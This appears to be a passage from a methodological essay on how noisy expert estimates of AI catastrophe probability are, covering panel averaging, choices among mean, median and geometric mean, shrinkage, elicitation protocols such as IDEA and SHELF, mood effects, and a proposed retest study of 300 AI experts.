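Suppose n people each answer k times, and an analyst averages all their answers in log-odds. If the people are a random sample of the field and their errors are independent, then

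**variance of the panel average = (between-person variance + occasion variance / k) / n**

Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation is 2.0 between people and 0.5 within one person. The first figure lies between the 1.06 of the imagined like-minded group and the 2.7 of the adversarial collaboration, and the second is towards the lower end of the noise measured in experiments on other subjects.

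| Panel | Total answers | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 25 people asked once | 25 | 0.412 |
| 25 people asked twice | 50 | 0.406 |
| 25 people asked ten times | 250 | 0.401 |
| 27 people asked once | 27 | 0.397 |
| 100 people asked once | 100 | 0.206 |

The standard error can't fall below 0.40, however often the organisers re-ask the 25 people. Adding two people lowers it more than collecting 225 extra answers from the same group. Re-asking helps more if the members largely agree with each other and their individual answers are noisy. With standard deviations of 1.06 between people and 0.8 within one person, unlimited repetition would cut the standard error from 0.27 to 0.21.

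The same noise matters much more to someone relying on a single answer. With a standard deviation of 0.5, an expert whose settled view is 10% will say 6% or less about one time in seven, and 16% or more about as often.

Asking the same people again is also the best way to measure change. If 25 people answer in March and a different 25 answer in June, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.58. If the same 25 people answer both times, the lasting differences between them cancel out and the standard error falls to 0.14, provided that any news affects them all equally.

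### Errors that everyone shares

The standard error of a panel's average shows how far it is likely to be from the average of the field the panel was drawn from, not how far the field's average is from the truth. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed a competition in which visitors to Dutch casinos guessed how many objects were in a giant champagne glass. In 2015 the glass held 22,186 casino chips, and the geometric mean of 407,622 guesses was 41,278, or 86% too high. Random error in an average of that many guesses is tiny, so almost all of the 86% was error the players shared. In the two previous years, with pearls and diamonds in the glass, the geometric mean was 19% and 32% too low.

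A mood shared across the field would affect estimates of AI catastrophe in the same way. With 1,000 respondents and the standard deviations assumed above, the standard error of the average is 0.065 in log-odds. If a frightening week added 0.34 to everyone's log-odds, roughly the effect of fear estimated earlier, the average would move by about five standard errors, which would look like a decisive change of opinion. A change in the wording of the question could do the same.

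Shared news is harder to classify, because learning from it is reasonable. But 100 experts who have read the same three papers supply far fewer than 100 independent judgments. Da and Huang (2015), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied a website where users forecast companies' earnings. The more public information users looked at first, the less weight they gave to what they knew privately. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the average of all the forecasts became less accurate because it contained less private knowledge. The same could happen in a survey if AI experts look up each other's numbers before answering.

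A survey's average also depends on who chooses to answer. The Harvard audience gave a mean of 50.5% before the talk, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. If people came because they were already worried, a larger audience would only have given a more precise average of worried people's views.

### Averaging one person's own answers

A person who can't consult anyone else can still answer twice and take the average. Vul and Pashler tested this in 2008 by asking people eight general-knowledge questions, then unexpectedly asking them again either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, especially after three weeks. The benefit of waiting is less certain, since van Dolder and van den Assem report that a preregistered replication by Steegen (2014) did not find it.

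Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, compared this method with asking a second person. They had 101 students guess the dates of 40 historical events twice. Half the students made their second guess without further instructions. The others had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and base their new estimate on those reasons.

| What the first guess was averaged with | Reduction in error | Guesses on opposite sides of the truth |
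|---|---|---|
| The same person's repeated guess | 0.3% | 7.9% of pairs |
| The same person's guess after assuming the first was wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person's guess | 7.1% | 17.6% |

The last column explains much of the pattern. Averaging two guesses partly cancels their errors when one is too early and the other too late, but when both are too early, the average is no better than picking one at random. People who guess a second time usually rely on the same knowledge, so they tend to make the same mistake.

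The advantage of assuming the first guess was wrong may be smaller than the table suggests. Students who simply repeated the task often gave the same date twice, so averaging their answers could not improve them. The difference between the two groups disappears on measures of accuracy that don't depend on how often people give the same answer twice.

The casino data provide a much larger test, because about 60,000 players a year submitted more than one guess. Van Dolder and van den Assem calculated that averaging ten guesses from one player was as accurate as averaging single guesses from between 1.6 and 2.0 people. Averaging an infinite number of guesses from one player would be only as accurate as averaging single guesses from about two people.

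Some of that gain came from players getting better at the task. Without learning, the value of unlimited answers from one person depends only on the two variances:

**equivalent number of people = 1 + occasion variance / between-person variance**

In the casinos this came to about 1.5, because the variance of players' lasting errors was about twice that of their random ones. With the standard deviations assumed for the AI panel, it is 1 + 0.25/4, or 1.06. An AI expert who answered every day for a year would be worth barely more than one expert who answered once. (This treats all lasting disagreement as error, which it must be if the aim is to find a single true probability.)

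Players who waited gained more from averaging. The correlation between a player's first two guesses was above 0.8 when both were entered at once and about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. The temporary part of this correlation halved about every eight days. If AI experts are similar, two answers given in the same week will share much of their noise, and k in the panel formula will overstate how many independent answers an expert has given. But the players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

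*The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) reports the experiment closest to an AI survey, because its participants gave probabilities. The 64 volunteers judged how likely it was that one American city had a larger population than another, and saw each pair four times. The researchers scored the answers by their average squared error, which would be 0.250 for someone who always answered 50%.

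| Estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| One answer | 0.252 |
| Average of two answers from one person | 0.250 |
| Average of one answer each from two people | 0.234 |

Averaging a person's own answers barely improved accuracy, even though those answers had a correlation of only 0.66. Adding a second person's answers did help, although different people's answers were also fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.57. Ariely and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which averaging combines people's knowledge if they know different things. If they have the same information and differ only by random error, the average settles on their common view, whether or not it is right. One person's repeated answers fit the second case. A panel of AI experts who have read the same arguments falls somewhere between the two, so adding a member may improve accuracy less than it did in this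 experiment.

### Mean, median or geometric mean

Averaging in log-odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. For five people, this means converting each probability to odds, multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root. News reports more often give the ordinary mean of the probabilities or the median. The three can differ a great deal, as they do for an invented panel whose members answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%:

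| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 13.2% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Middle answer rises from 5% to 8% | 13.8% | 8% | 3.8% |
| Highest answer rises from 50% to 70% | 17.2% | 5% | 4.1% |

Each summary is sensitive to a different person's answer. The mean depends mostly on the most worried member and barely changes if the least worried one says one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand. The geometric mean depends heavily on that difference, although it may only reflect a choice about how many zeros to write. If anyone answers 0%, the geometric mean is zero. The median doesn't change when either extreme moves, but in a panel this small it has all the noise of the middle person's answer.

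Noise also raises the mean of small probabilities. Suppose a person's settled view is 0.1%, but she is equally likely to answer 1% or 0.01%. The mean of those two answers is 0.505%, about five times her settled view, because the upward error adds 0.9 percentage points and the downward error subtracts only 0.09. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 0.1%. A larger sample doesn't help, since a panel of 1,000 such people would still have a mean of about 0.5%. The pull towards 50% described earlier is a separate bias, which raises a person's typical answer. In this example her typical answer is right, and the bias comes from taking the arithmetic mean.

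The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the panel's members update on new evidence before or after the analyst combines their answers. If everyone learns something that adds 0.81 to their log-odds, the panel's average log-odds rise by 0.81 too, which moves the geometric mean from 3.5% to 7.5%. The order does matter for the arithmetic mean. If the members of the invented panel update first, their mean becomes 20%, but an analyst who applies the same evidence to the original mean of 13.2% gets 26%. Reweighting the experts in light of the evidence can fix this, but few surveys do it.

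On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the median, which was more accurate than the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved all three methods, and by more than switching between them did. The methods can't be compared this way for AI catastrophe, because there are no resolved outcomes to check the estimates against.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging experts' probabilities. If one expert has taken everything into account and the others add nothing, but nobody knows which expert that is, the right probability is the mean of their answers. For two experts who say 1% and 10%, that is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. The essay also points out that harm depends on probability rather than log-odds. If one engineer says a bridge has a 20% chance of collapsing today and another says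 one in a billion, nobody should drive across it, even though the geometric mean is about 1 in 60,000.

A reader of the essay replied with an example in which ten people estimate the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. The mean is a good choice only if there is a real chance that the person who gave the highest answer is the informed one.

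Sometimes no kind of average is right. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, find independent evidence against an event, and each arrive at 25%. Combining their evidence would give 10%. For this reason some forecasters multiply the average log-odds by a number above 1, which is called extremizing. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), extremizing has improved scores in forecasting tournaments, but the plain geometric mean is exact if the experts are all repeating the same evidence. Multiplying by 1.5 would reduce the invented panel's 3.5% to 0.7%. Forecasters normally choose the multiplier by testing it on past questions. On the Metaculus questions, 1.5 improved the geometric mean's scores and 2.5 made them worse. AI catastrophe has no past record from which to choose a multiplier, so there is no good reason to extremize.

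If each expert has answered several times, an analyst can first average each person's answers in log-odds, which keeps symmetrical noise from inflating small estimates. She can then take the mean of the resulting probabilities across experts if she thinks any one of them might be right.

### How far to trust one answer

An expert's noise limits how closely her answers can track the truth. If she forecasts many events, the random part of her answers is unrelated to what happens, so

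**highest possible correlation with the truth = √reliability**

For the volunteers who judged city populations, a reliability of 0.66 gives a limit of 0.81. The limit is well above the reliability, so moderate noise still leaves room for good judgment. An expert can still fall short of the limit by being consistently wrong. The formula applies across many questions, so it can't be used to check one person's estimate of one catastrophe.

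Reliability is more useful for interpreting a surprising answer. When someone gives an unusually high number, part of the reason may be that noise pushed it up that day. The best guess at her settled view is therefore closer to the group's average:

**estimated settled view = group average + reliability × (her answer − group average)**

with everything in log-odds. Suppose an expert says 30% and her group's average is 3%. With standard deviations of 2.0 between people and 0.5 within one person, the reliability is 0.94 and the estimate of her settled view is 27%. In the like-minded group, with 1.06 between people and 0.8 within, it is 0.64 and the estimate falls to 14%. If she has answered four times and her average is 30%, her answers deserve more weight, and the estimate is 24%.

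Statisticians call this shrinkage. It matters most for the numbers that attract attention, since journalists quote people for saying something striking.

Shrinkage estimates what the expert would say on average, and doesn't show that the group is right about AI. Moving her estimate further towards the group's would treat her lasting disagreement as a mistake, when she may have noticed something the others have missed. The result also depends on which group is chosen. An estimate of 5% from a machine-learning researcher who works on safety would go down if her group were superforecasters and up if it were people concerned about AI risk.

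### Experts in two camps

Some statistical methods for combining estimates assume that individuals' views centre on a common truth. *Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates* describes one in which expertise determines how precisely each person perceives that truth. Critics could object that AI experts' views don't scatter around a single centre. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the survey as finding two polarised camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

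If that is right, the average mostly measures how many people from each camp were invited. Combining the final medians from the adversarial collaboration, 0.12% and 20%, gives these results:

| Share of the panel from the concerned camp | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 10% |
| 70% | 4.8% | 14% |

None of these figures describes the typical member of either camp. Neither does the median, which jumps from one camp to the other when the majority changes. Analysts who combine doctors' judgments for clinical trials face a similar problem, and *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) mentions a proposal to divide experts who disagree strongly into optimists and pessimists. Reporting an average for each camp would be more informative than reporting a single average that hardly anyone believes.

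But the camps may be less distinct than they look. The adversarial collaboration's organisers deliberately recruited from two extremes. The 2022 tournament didn't recruit that way, and all but two of its 29 AI experts were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, with no obvious gap in the middle. Even if there are two camps, someone who has to make a decision still needs one probability. If she thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, she should use the mean of 10%, even though nobody holds that opinion.

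### When the instability matters

One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that differences in the numbers could matter less than people suppose. The participant wrote that the policy response to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies should be the same as the response to a 25% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the participant as saying that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". If so, an expert's drift from 10% to 20% has no practical importance.

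Whether the participant is right depends on the policy. Suppose safety testing is justified if the risk is above 0.5%, and a long moratorium on AI development only if it is above 12%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% should both support testing but disagree about the moratorium. An expert whose settled view is 10%, with noise of 0.5, will support testing every time she is asked, but she will favour the moratorium about one time in three, even if she has learned nothing new between answers.

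Even then, her mistake may be small. If the true risk is 10%, a moratorium that would break even at 12% returns about 83% of its cost, so adopting it wastes about 17% of that cost. If the true risk is 0.1%, it wastes more than 99%. Noise is most likely to reverse a decision when the two options are nearly equal in value, which is also when the wrong choice does the least harm. But noise can do more harm if changing course is expensive. A government that imposed a moratorium after hearing an estimate of 15% in March and lifted it after hearing 7% in June would pay for the disruption twice and get little protection.

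The sceptic's argument also doesn't help with deciding how much to spend. Preventing a 25% risk is worth 25 times as much as preventing a 1% risk of the same disaster, and governments have to spend money on other dangers too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress this need to prioritise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Occasion noise alone is a weak basis for their conclusion. A typical error of 0.5 in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.6, while the sceptics and the concerned group differ by a factor of about 200. If estimates of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to use, it is mainly because the two groups disagree so much and there is no way to check who is right.

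In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) thinks policymakers should ask for more than a probability. He proposes dividing 100% between evidence that a catastrophe will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance. She might also mean 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, since in both cases a quarter of the evidence is for catastrophe.

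Lohn's distinction suggests one reason some experts' estimates could be less stable than others'. Moving 0.2 percentage points from ignorance to "for" doubles the second expert's probability from 25% to 50%, while moving the same amount from "against" to "for" raises the first expert's from 25% to only 25.2%. An official who heard only "25%" from both wouldn't know that the second might say 50% next month after reading a single paper. The second expert's answer supports funding research more than it supports committing to an expensive policy that would be hard to reverse.

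## Procedures that make estimates steadier

Engineers and risk analysts have worked since the 1970s on ways to get better judgments from experts. A good procedure can make an expert's answers vary less and make them more accurate. Researchers can check the first by asking the same expert again, but they can check accuracy only on questions with known outcomes. Almost all the research has measured accuracy, so it provides weak evidence about steadiness, because people can become more accurate by learning something new and steadier by repeating a mistake.

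### Private estimates followed by discussion

The IDEA protocol is named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. Each expert researches the question alone and privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, with reasons. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss why they differ, and "consider the opposite" by looking for reasons why the event may or may not happen. Each then gives a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these. The discussion is meant to deal with misread questions and overlooked evidence.

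In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues tried the protocol with Australian defence experts who were estimating how many aircraft of a new type the air force would lose. They scored nine experts on 14 questions with known answers. In the first round, the average expert's 90% ranges contained the right answer only 36% of the time. After the discussion, eight of the nine captured more of the answers in their ranges, typically two or three more, and seven gave more accurate best estimates. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions twice, since the study had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion. The simple average of the first-round answers was already good, with ranges that captured 93% of the right answers, and the discussion barely improved it.

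In SHELF, another protocol, experts discuss their private judgments in a workshop until they agree on a shared one. They aim for the view that a rational, impartial observer would take after listening to them. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends four to eight experts and a trained facilitator who draws out quiet members and restrains dominant ones. Before the workshop, the organisers collect the relevant evidence in a dossier, and the experts refer to it throughout. O'Hagan recommends this because people give too much weight to whatever evidence comes to mind easily. The dossier might also reduce occasion noise, since an expert who reads it in both March and June should be more likely to think of the same considerations each time. Researchers could check this prediction with a retest.

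SHELF would need adapting for AI catastrophe because it is designed for uncertain quantities, such as the number of long-term illnesses among people over 85, for which experts give a plausible range, a median and quartiles. O'Hagan advises against inviting people whose opinions are too firm or who would defer to another participant. A SHELF workshop on AI might therefore exclude many of the best-known figures on both sides, and the rest would probably agree more easily whether or not they learned anything from the discussion.

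In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously in two or more rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They generally don't meet, so a senior or talkative member can't dominate, but they also have less chance to question each other's arguments. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a version that asked for probability judgments, the experts' answers showed that they had either not read or not fully understood the detailed instructions it had emailed them.

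O'Hagan says nobody knows which protocol is best. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign many real experts to different protocols and ask them many questions whose answers later become known. Testing which protocol makes experts steadiest would be easier, because researchers would only have to ask the experts the same questions again.

### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain that an expert's score is the product of two measures. The first is how well her ranges match the true answers, about nine in ten of which should fall inside her 90% ranges. The second is how informative her ranges are, with narrower ones scoring higher.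 Experts whose ranges match the answers too poorly get no weight.

Colson and Cooke tested the model on 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 studies. The performance-weighted combinations were much more informative, although their ranges matched the true answers somewhat less well.

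The method addresses lasting differences in skill between experts but doesn't make any individual's estimates steadier. It can make the panel's average noisier if most of the weight goes to two or three people, because fewer people's random errors cancel out.

Suitable calibration questions are also hard to write for AI catastrophe, because they should resemble the main question and nobody knows the answer to any question much like it. Short-range questions about AI are the nearest substitute, but so far they have not shown a difference in accuracy between superforecasters and domain experts. Writing suitable questions is difficult even for aircraft losses. In the defence study, the first ten calibration questions asked for ratios while the main questions asked for numbers of aircraft, and the researchers noticed only after the experts had received them.

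Another problem is that probabilities need far more calibration questions than quantities do, as Hanea and colleagues point out. An estimate of a quantity can be slightly or badly wrong, but an event either happens or doesn't. Suppose one expert gives a 3% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and another gives 0.3%. The chance that at least one of the events happens is 95% if the first expert is right and 26% if the second is, so even 100 questions may not show who is better. The panels that Colson and Cooke analysed answered between 7 and 17 questions.

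### Training, teamwork and selection

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence about reducing random error. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that divides forecasters' errors into the three parts in its title. It gives the example of someone forecasting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. Knowing nothing else, she should say 25%. If she learns the result of the first toss, she should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. This variation is information because it follows the outcome. If the result she hears is secretly from an unrelated coin, she gives the same two answers, but the variation is noise because it no longer follows the outcome. If she wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she is biased, and her forecast before hearing any result is 36%.

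For real events, the model adds up all the signals for and against an event into a total, S, and the event happens if S is above zero. R is the forecaster's own reading of that total. Then

**bias = average of R − average of S**

**information = covariance of R and S**

**noise = variance of R − covariance of R and S**

The variance of S is fixed at 1, so a noise of 1 means irrelevant signals affect the forecaster as much as all existing relevant signals could.

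Satopää and colleagues applied the model to geopolitical forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. The tournament's organisers had randomly assigned some volunteers to a tutorial on probability and some to work in teams. Each year they also put the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, in teams together. The last three columns show how much each change lowered the Brier score, the measure of error.

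| Comparison | Noise | From less noise | From less bias | From more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without and with training | 0.91 to 0.70 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.77 to 0.54 | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.65 to 0.28 | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

The training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although it was designed to correct biases. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it taught people to turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently, for example by recognising that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1. Team members could see each other's forecasts, which may have discouraged erratic ones. The superforecasters' low noise is harder to interpret. Noisy forecasters were unlikely to qualify, and selecting steady people makes a panel's answers steadier without making any individual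 steadier.

Noise in this model is also broader than occasion noise, because each group's single noise figure includes any variation unrelated to the outcome. Someone who always overrates the chance of war and underrates the chance of a trade deal adds to it, even if she would give the same answers next week. The results therefore show that training and teamwork made forecasts more accurate by reducing this broader noise, but they don't show that the same person became more likely to repeat an answer.

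The method needs many events with known outcomes, so it can't measure the noise in forecasts of AI catastrophe alone. Analysts can use it to find which procedures reduce noise in other forecasts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the method to language models trained with different rewards for accurate forecasts. Some rewards reduced noise, while others increased it, which offset part of the models' gains from less bias and more information. If people respond similarly, the choice of scoring rule could affect how steady their forecasts are.

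### Breaking the question into parts

An expert can estimate the probability of catastrophe by considering a related event first. She gives the probability that the event will happen, then the probability of catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't. An analyst combines the three answers:

**P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)**

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments that compared this method with direct answers. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, and the researchers repeated the questionnaire to measure reliability. The combined answers were more reliable and more accurate than the direct ones. This is rare evidence that a procedure makes people's own answers steadier, but general-knowledge questions are very different from forecasts of AI catastrophe.

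How much decomposition reduces noise depends on the parts into which the estimate is split. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a general formula for the random error. Suppose, for example, that every answer an expert gives has independent noise of 0.42 in log-odds. If she says 10% directly, her answer has a standard deviation of about 3.8 percentage points. If she instead gives an event a 50% chance and puts the risk at 12% if it happens and 8% if it doesn't, the combined answer is still 10%, but the standard deviation falls to 2.7 points because the errors in the two conditional answers partly cancel out. If the two risks are 18% and 2%, the standard deviation is 3.5 points and most of the benefit is gone. Decomposition therefore reduces noise most when the event makes little difference to the risk, which is also when readers learn least about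 why the expert is worried.

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps, as Carlsmith did, does not necessarily make an estimate steadier. Six steps at 60% give 4.7%. If each step has independent noise of 0.42 in log-odds, the final answer has noise of about 0.43, so the chain is no steadier than a direct answer. With six steps at 35%, the noise rises to about 0.67. Moods can make a chain much less steady because they may affect every step in the same direction. If fear adds 0.34 to the log-odds of a direct answer of 4.7%, the answer rises to 6.4%. If it adds the same amount to each of the six 60% steps, the final answer rises to 9.7%.

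Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using diagrams of conditional probabilities, partly so that forecasters can avoid tiny numbers for as long as possible. They also suggest letting people practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. Both are ideas for future tournaments, and the paper does not test whether they make tiny estimates steadier.

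### Coherence checks and reference events

When an expert gives several related probabilities, an analyst can check them for consistency. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, participants estimated the probability of catastrophe, the probability of a possible crux and the probability of catastrophe if the crux occurred. Someone who answers 1%, 10% and 50% has made a mistake, because a 10% chance of a 50% risk means the probability of catastrophe is at least 5%.

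Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to revise answers like these. They dropped 13 of 647 sets of forecasts (2%). They dropped six because participants declined to revise their answers or gave new ones that were still inconsistent, and seven because the answers implied that catastrophe was either impossible or certain if the crux did not occur, which they took to be a mistake.

The low figure suggests that participants were careful, but the check is easy to pass. Three probabilities picked at random would be consistent half the time. Coherence checks target arithmetic slips and misread questions, and the project did not measure whether correcting these made people steadier or more accurate. An expert's answers can also be consistent with one another in both March and June even if they are all much higher in June.

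Comparing AI catastrophe with events of known probability, such as death by lightning, is meant to help with a different problem: people have little feeling for very small numbers. O'Hagan asked people on a training course how long to allow for a drive to Heathrow airport. Some were asked for a time they were 95% sure of not exceeding, and others for a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. If people treat a 5% risk as almost no risk, they may find it even harder to choose between 0.1% and 0.01%.

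Reference events can also pull answers towards themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's list of mostly rare events, together with a change to a "1 in X" format, cut the public's estimates of extinction several hundred thousandfold. O'Hagan found a milder effect when he asked people on his courses for the probabilities that a census had counted more than 2 million and more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both. Using the same list in every round of a survey might make experts' estimates steadier, but a different list could produce different estimates that are just as steady. To avoid examples, an organiser could ask first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a figure within that range.

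### Written reasons and second estimates

In both IDEA and SHELF, experts are asked to explain their numbers. Writing out reasons might reduce occasion noise by making an expert review her main arguments each time, but none of the studies of these protocols described here tests this. Written reasons most clearly help people who read the answers later. Without those from the adversarial collaboration, readers could not tell whether an estimate changed because of new regulation or because someone corrected a typing error.

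In an experiment, Herzog and Hertwig asked people to assume that their first answer was wrong and then give a second. This made the two answers differ more, which made their average more accurate. On a retest, someone who follows this instruction would look less steady than someone who repeats her first number. Organisers should therefore keep these second estimates separate from the ones they use to measure noise.

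### Reducing the effect of mood

*Emotions and Decision Making*, a review by Lerner and colleagues, covers several ways of limiting the influence of unrelated feelings, the simplest of which is to wait. In one experiment, anger changed people's decisions immediately but not after a 10-minute delay. A survey could let experts postpone their answers if they have just had bad news. However, people in a strong mood are often unwilling to wait, and a delay of minutes will not help someone who has been in a low mood for months.

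Schwarz and Clore's weather experiment is the main evidence that naming the cause of a mood reduces its effect on judgment. Such successes may be exceptions, according to the review. In a later study, disgust made people more willing to get rid of their possessions even after the researchers had warned them about this effect. A survey question about mood might therefore help, but it may not remove the bias.

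Expecting to justify a judgment may work better. In a 1998 experiment by Lerner and colleagues, when people expected to explain their decisions to an expert audience, unrelated anger had less influence on the punishments they chose. They were just as angry as the other participants but paid more attention to the relevant facts. This result is the best reason to think that written explanations could make experts' estimates of AI catastrophe steadier, as long as the experts know that someone knowledgeable will read what they write.

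Trying to suppress a feeling tends to be counterproductive. Reappraisal, or thinking differently about whatever caused the feeling, reduces it more effectively. This makes sense for an expert who is upset about a rejected paper, but if she is afraid because of what she saw an AI system do, reappraisal might also remove a justified worry.

Averaging an expert's answers from several days reduces the effect of mood without requiring anyone to identify it. If moods on those days are independent, averaging four answers halves the standard deviation that mood adds. The days need to be far enough apart for moods to change, because averaging answers from a single bad month won't remove that month's effect. These predictions follow from how averaging works, but no one has tested them on estimates of AI catastrophe.

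### When steadiness comes from anchoring

An expert who can see her earlier answer may change it less without improving her judgment. If she moves only halfway from that answer to the number she would have given without seeing it, an analyst will measure only half the real noise in her estimates.

Group procedures can have a similar effect. Suppose a panel's estimates have standard deviations of 2.0 between experts and 0.5 within each expert, and everyone moves halfway to a fixed group median. This halves both figures, so each expert is steadier and the panel agrees more. But reliability is still 0.94, because the lasting differences between experts have shrunk in the same proportion as the noise within each expert. Reporting only the drop in noise would make the procedure look more useful than it was.

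Moving an estimate towards the group's is reasonable if other members have better arguments, but it can also remove disagreement that reflects real knowledge. Satopää and colleagues favour noise reduction but warn that it could make forecasters interpret evidence too uniformly.

The same risk applies to reciprocal scoring, a method proposed by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock. Organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median forecast. The teams get feedback within days on questions that will not resolve for decades, which could teach them to answer more consistently. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that the teams may agree because they share a misconception. An expert who has noticed a danger that most others have missed would also score better by predicting the others' mistake.

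### A design for the missing study

Three hundred AI experts would be enough for a useful study of occasion noise. The organisers should recruit them from the whole field, since a sample from two opposing camps would inflate reliability. The main question should be one for which few people have a ready answer, such as the probability that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 15% of the world's population within some five-year period before 2090. Its wording should stay the same every time, and the form should accept decimals. The organisers can make earlier answers harder to remember by mixing this question with a dozen others and never showing previous answers.

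Each expert would first answer on a randomly chosen day within an eight-week period, so that no single news story affects all the first answers. The organisers would then randomly divide the experts into two groups of 150. The short-interval group would answer again after three days and 14 days. The long-interval group would answer again after six months, and again three days later. Another 100 experts would answer for the first time at six months.

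In two-thirds of sessions, chosen at random, experts would start by rating how cheerful, anxious, angry and tired they felt. In the rest, they would give these ratings after forecasting, because thinking about a mood can weaken its effect. At the end of every session, they would say what had caused their mood and list any news or arguments that had changed their view of AI. Two people who can't see the forecasts would keep a dated log of important AI news.

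| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Same person three days apart, with no relevant news | Occasion noise, including short moods |
| Changes over 3 days and over 14 days | How quickly temporary influences fade |
| Changes over days and over six months | Learning and other slow changes, beyond occasion noise |
| Experts who first answer just before and just after a logged event | The shared response to that event |
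| Same person on days with different moods that AI did not cause | The link between incidental mood and the estimate |
| Mood ratings before and after the forecasts | The effect of drawing attention to mood |
| Long-interval group and first-time group at six months | The effect of having answered before |

Answering repeatedly can change people's estimates, which drifted down in *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments*. Without a comparison group answering for the first time, an analyst could mistake such a drift for a response to news.

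If occasion noise is 0.5, changes over three days will have a standard deviation of about 0.71. If changes over six months have a standard deviation of 0.90, subtracting the variances leaves 0.31, so learning and other slow changes have a standard deviation of about 0.56. With 150 people in each group, the study would have roughly an 84% chance of detecting a difference this large, provided the changes follow a bell curve. A few people who add or remove zeros could easily distort the calculation, so the analyst should also report the median change and analyse answers of 0% separately.

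The mood comparison would still show only a correlation unless the organisers add a session in which they randomly assign experts to watch a sad or neutral film before giving their estimates.

Some experts will remember their earlier answers despite these precautions. After the last forecast, the organisers should ask everyone to recall their first answer. If the experts who recall it correctly changed their estimates much less than the others did, the measured noise is probably too low. The organisers could then show a random half of the experts their previous answer and let everyone revise their latest answer. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the steadiness in other projects, where experts can still see their earlier forecasts, comes from seeing the old number.
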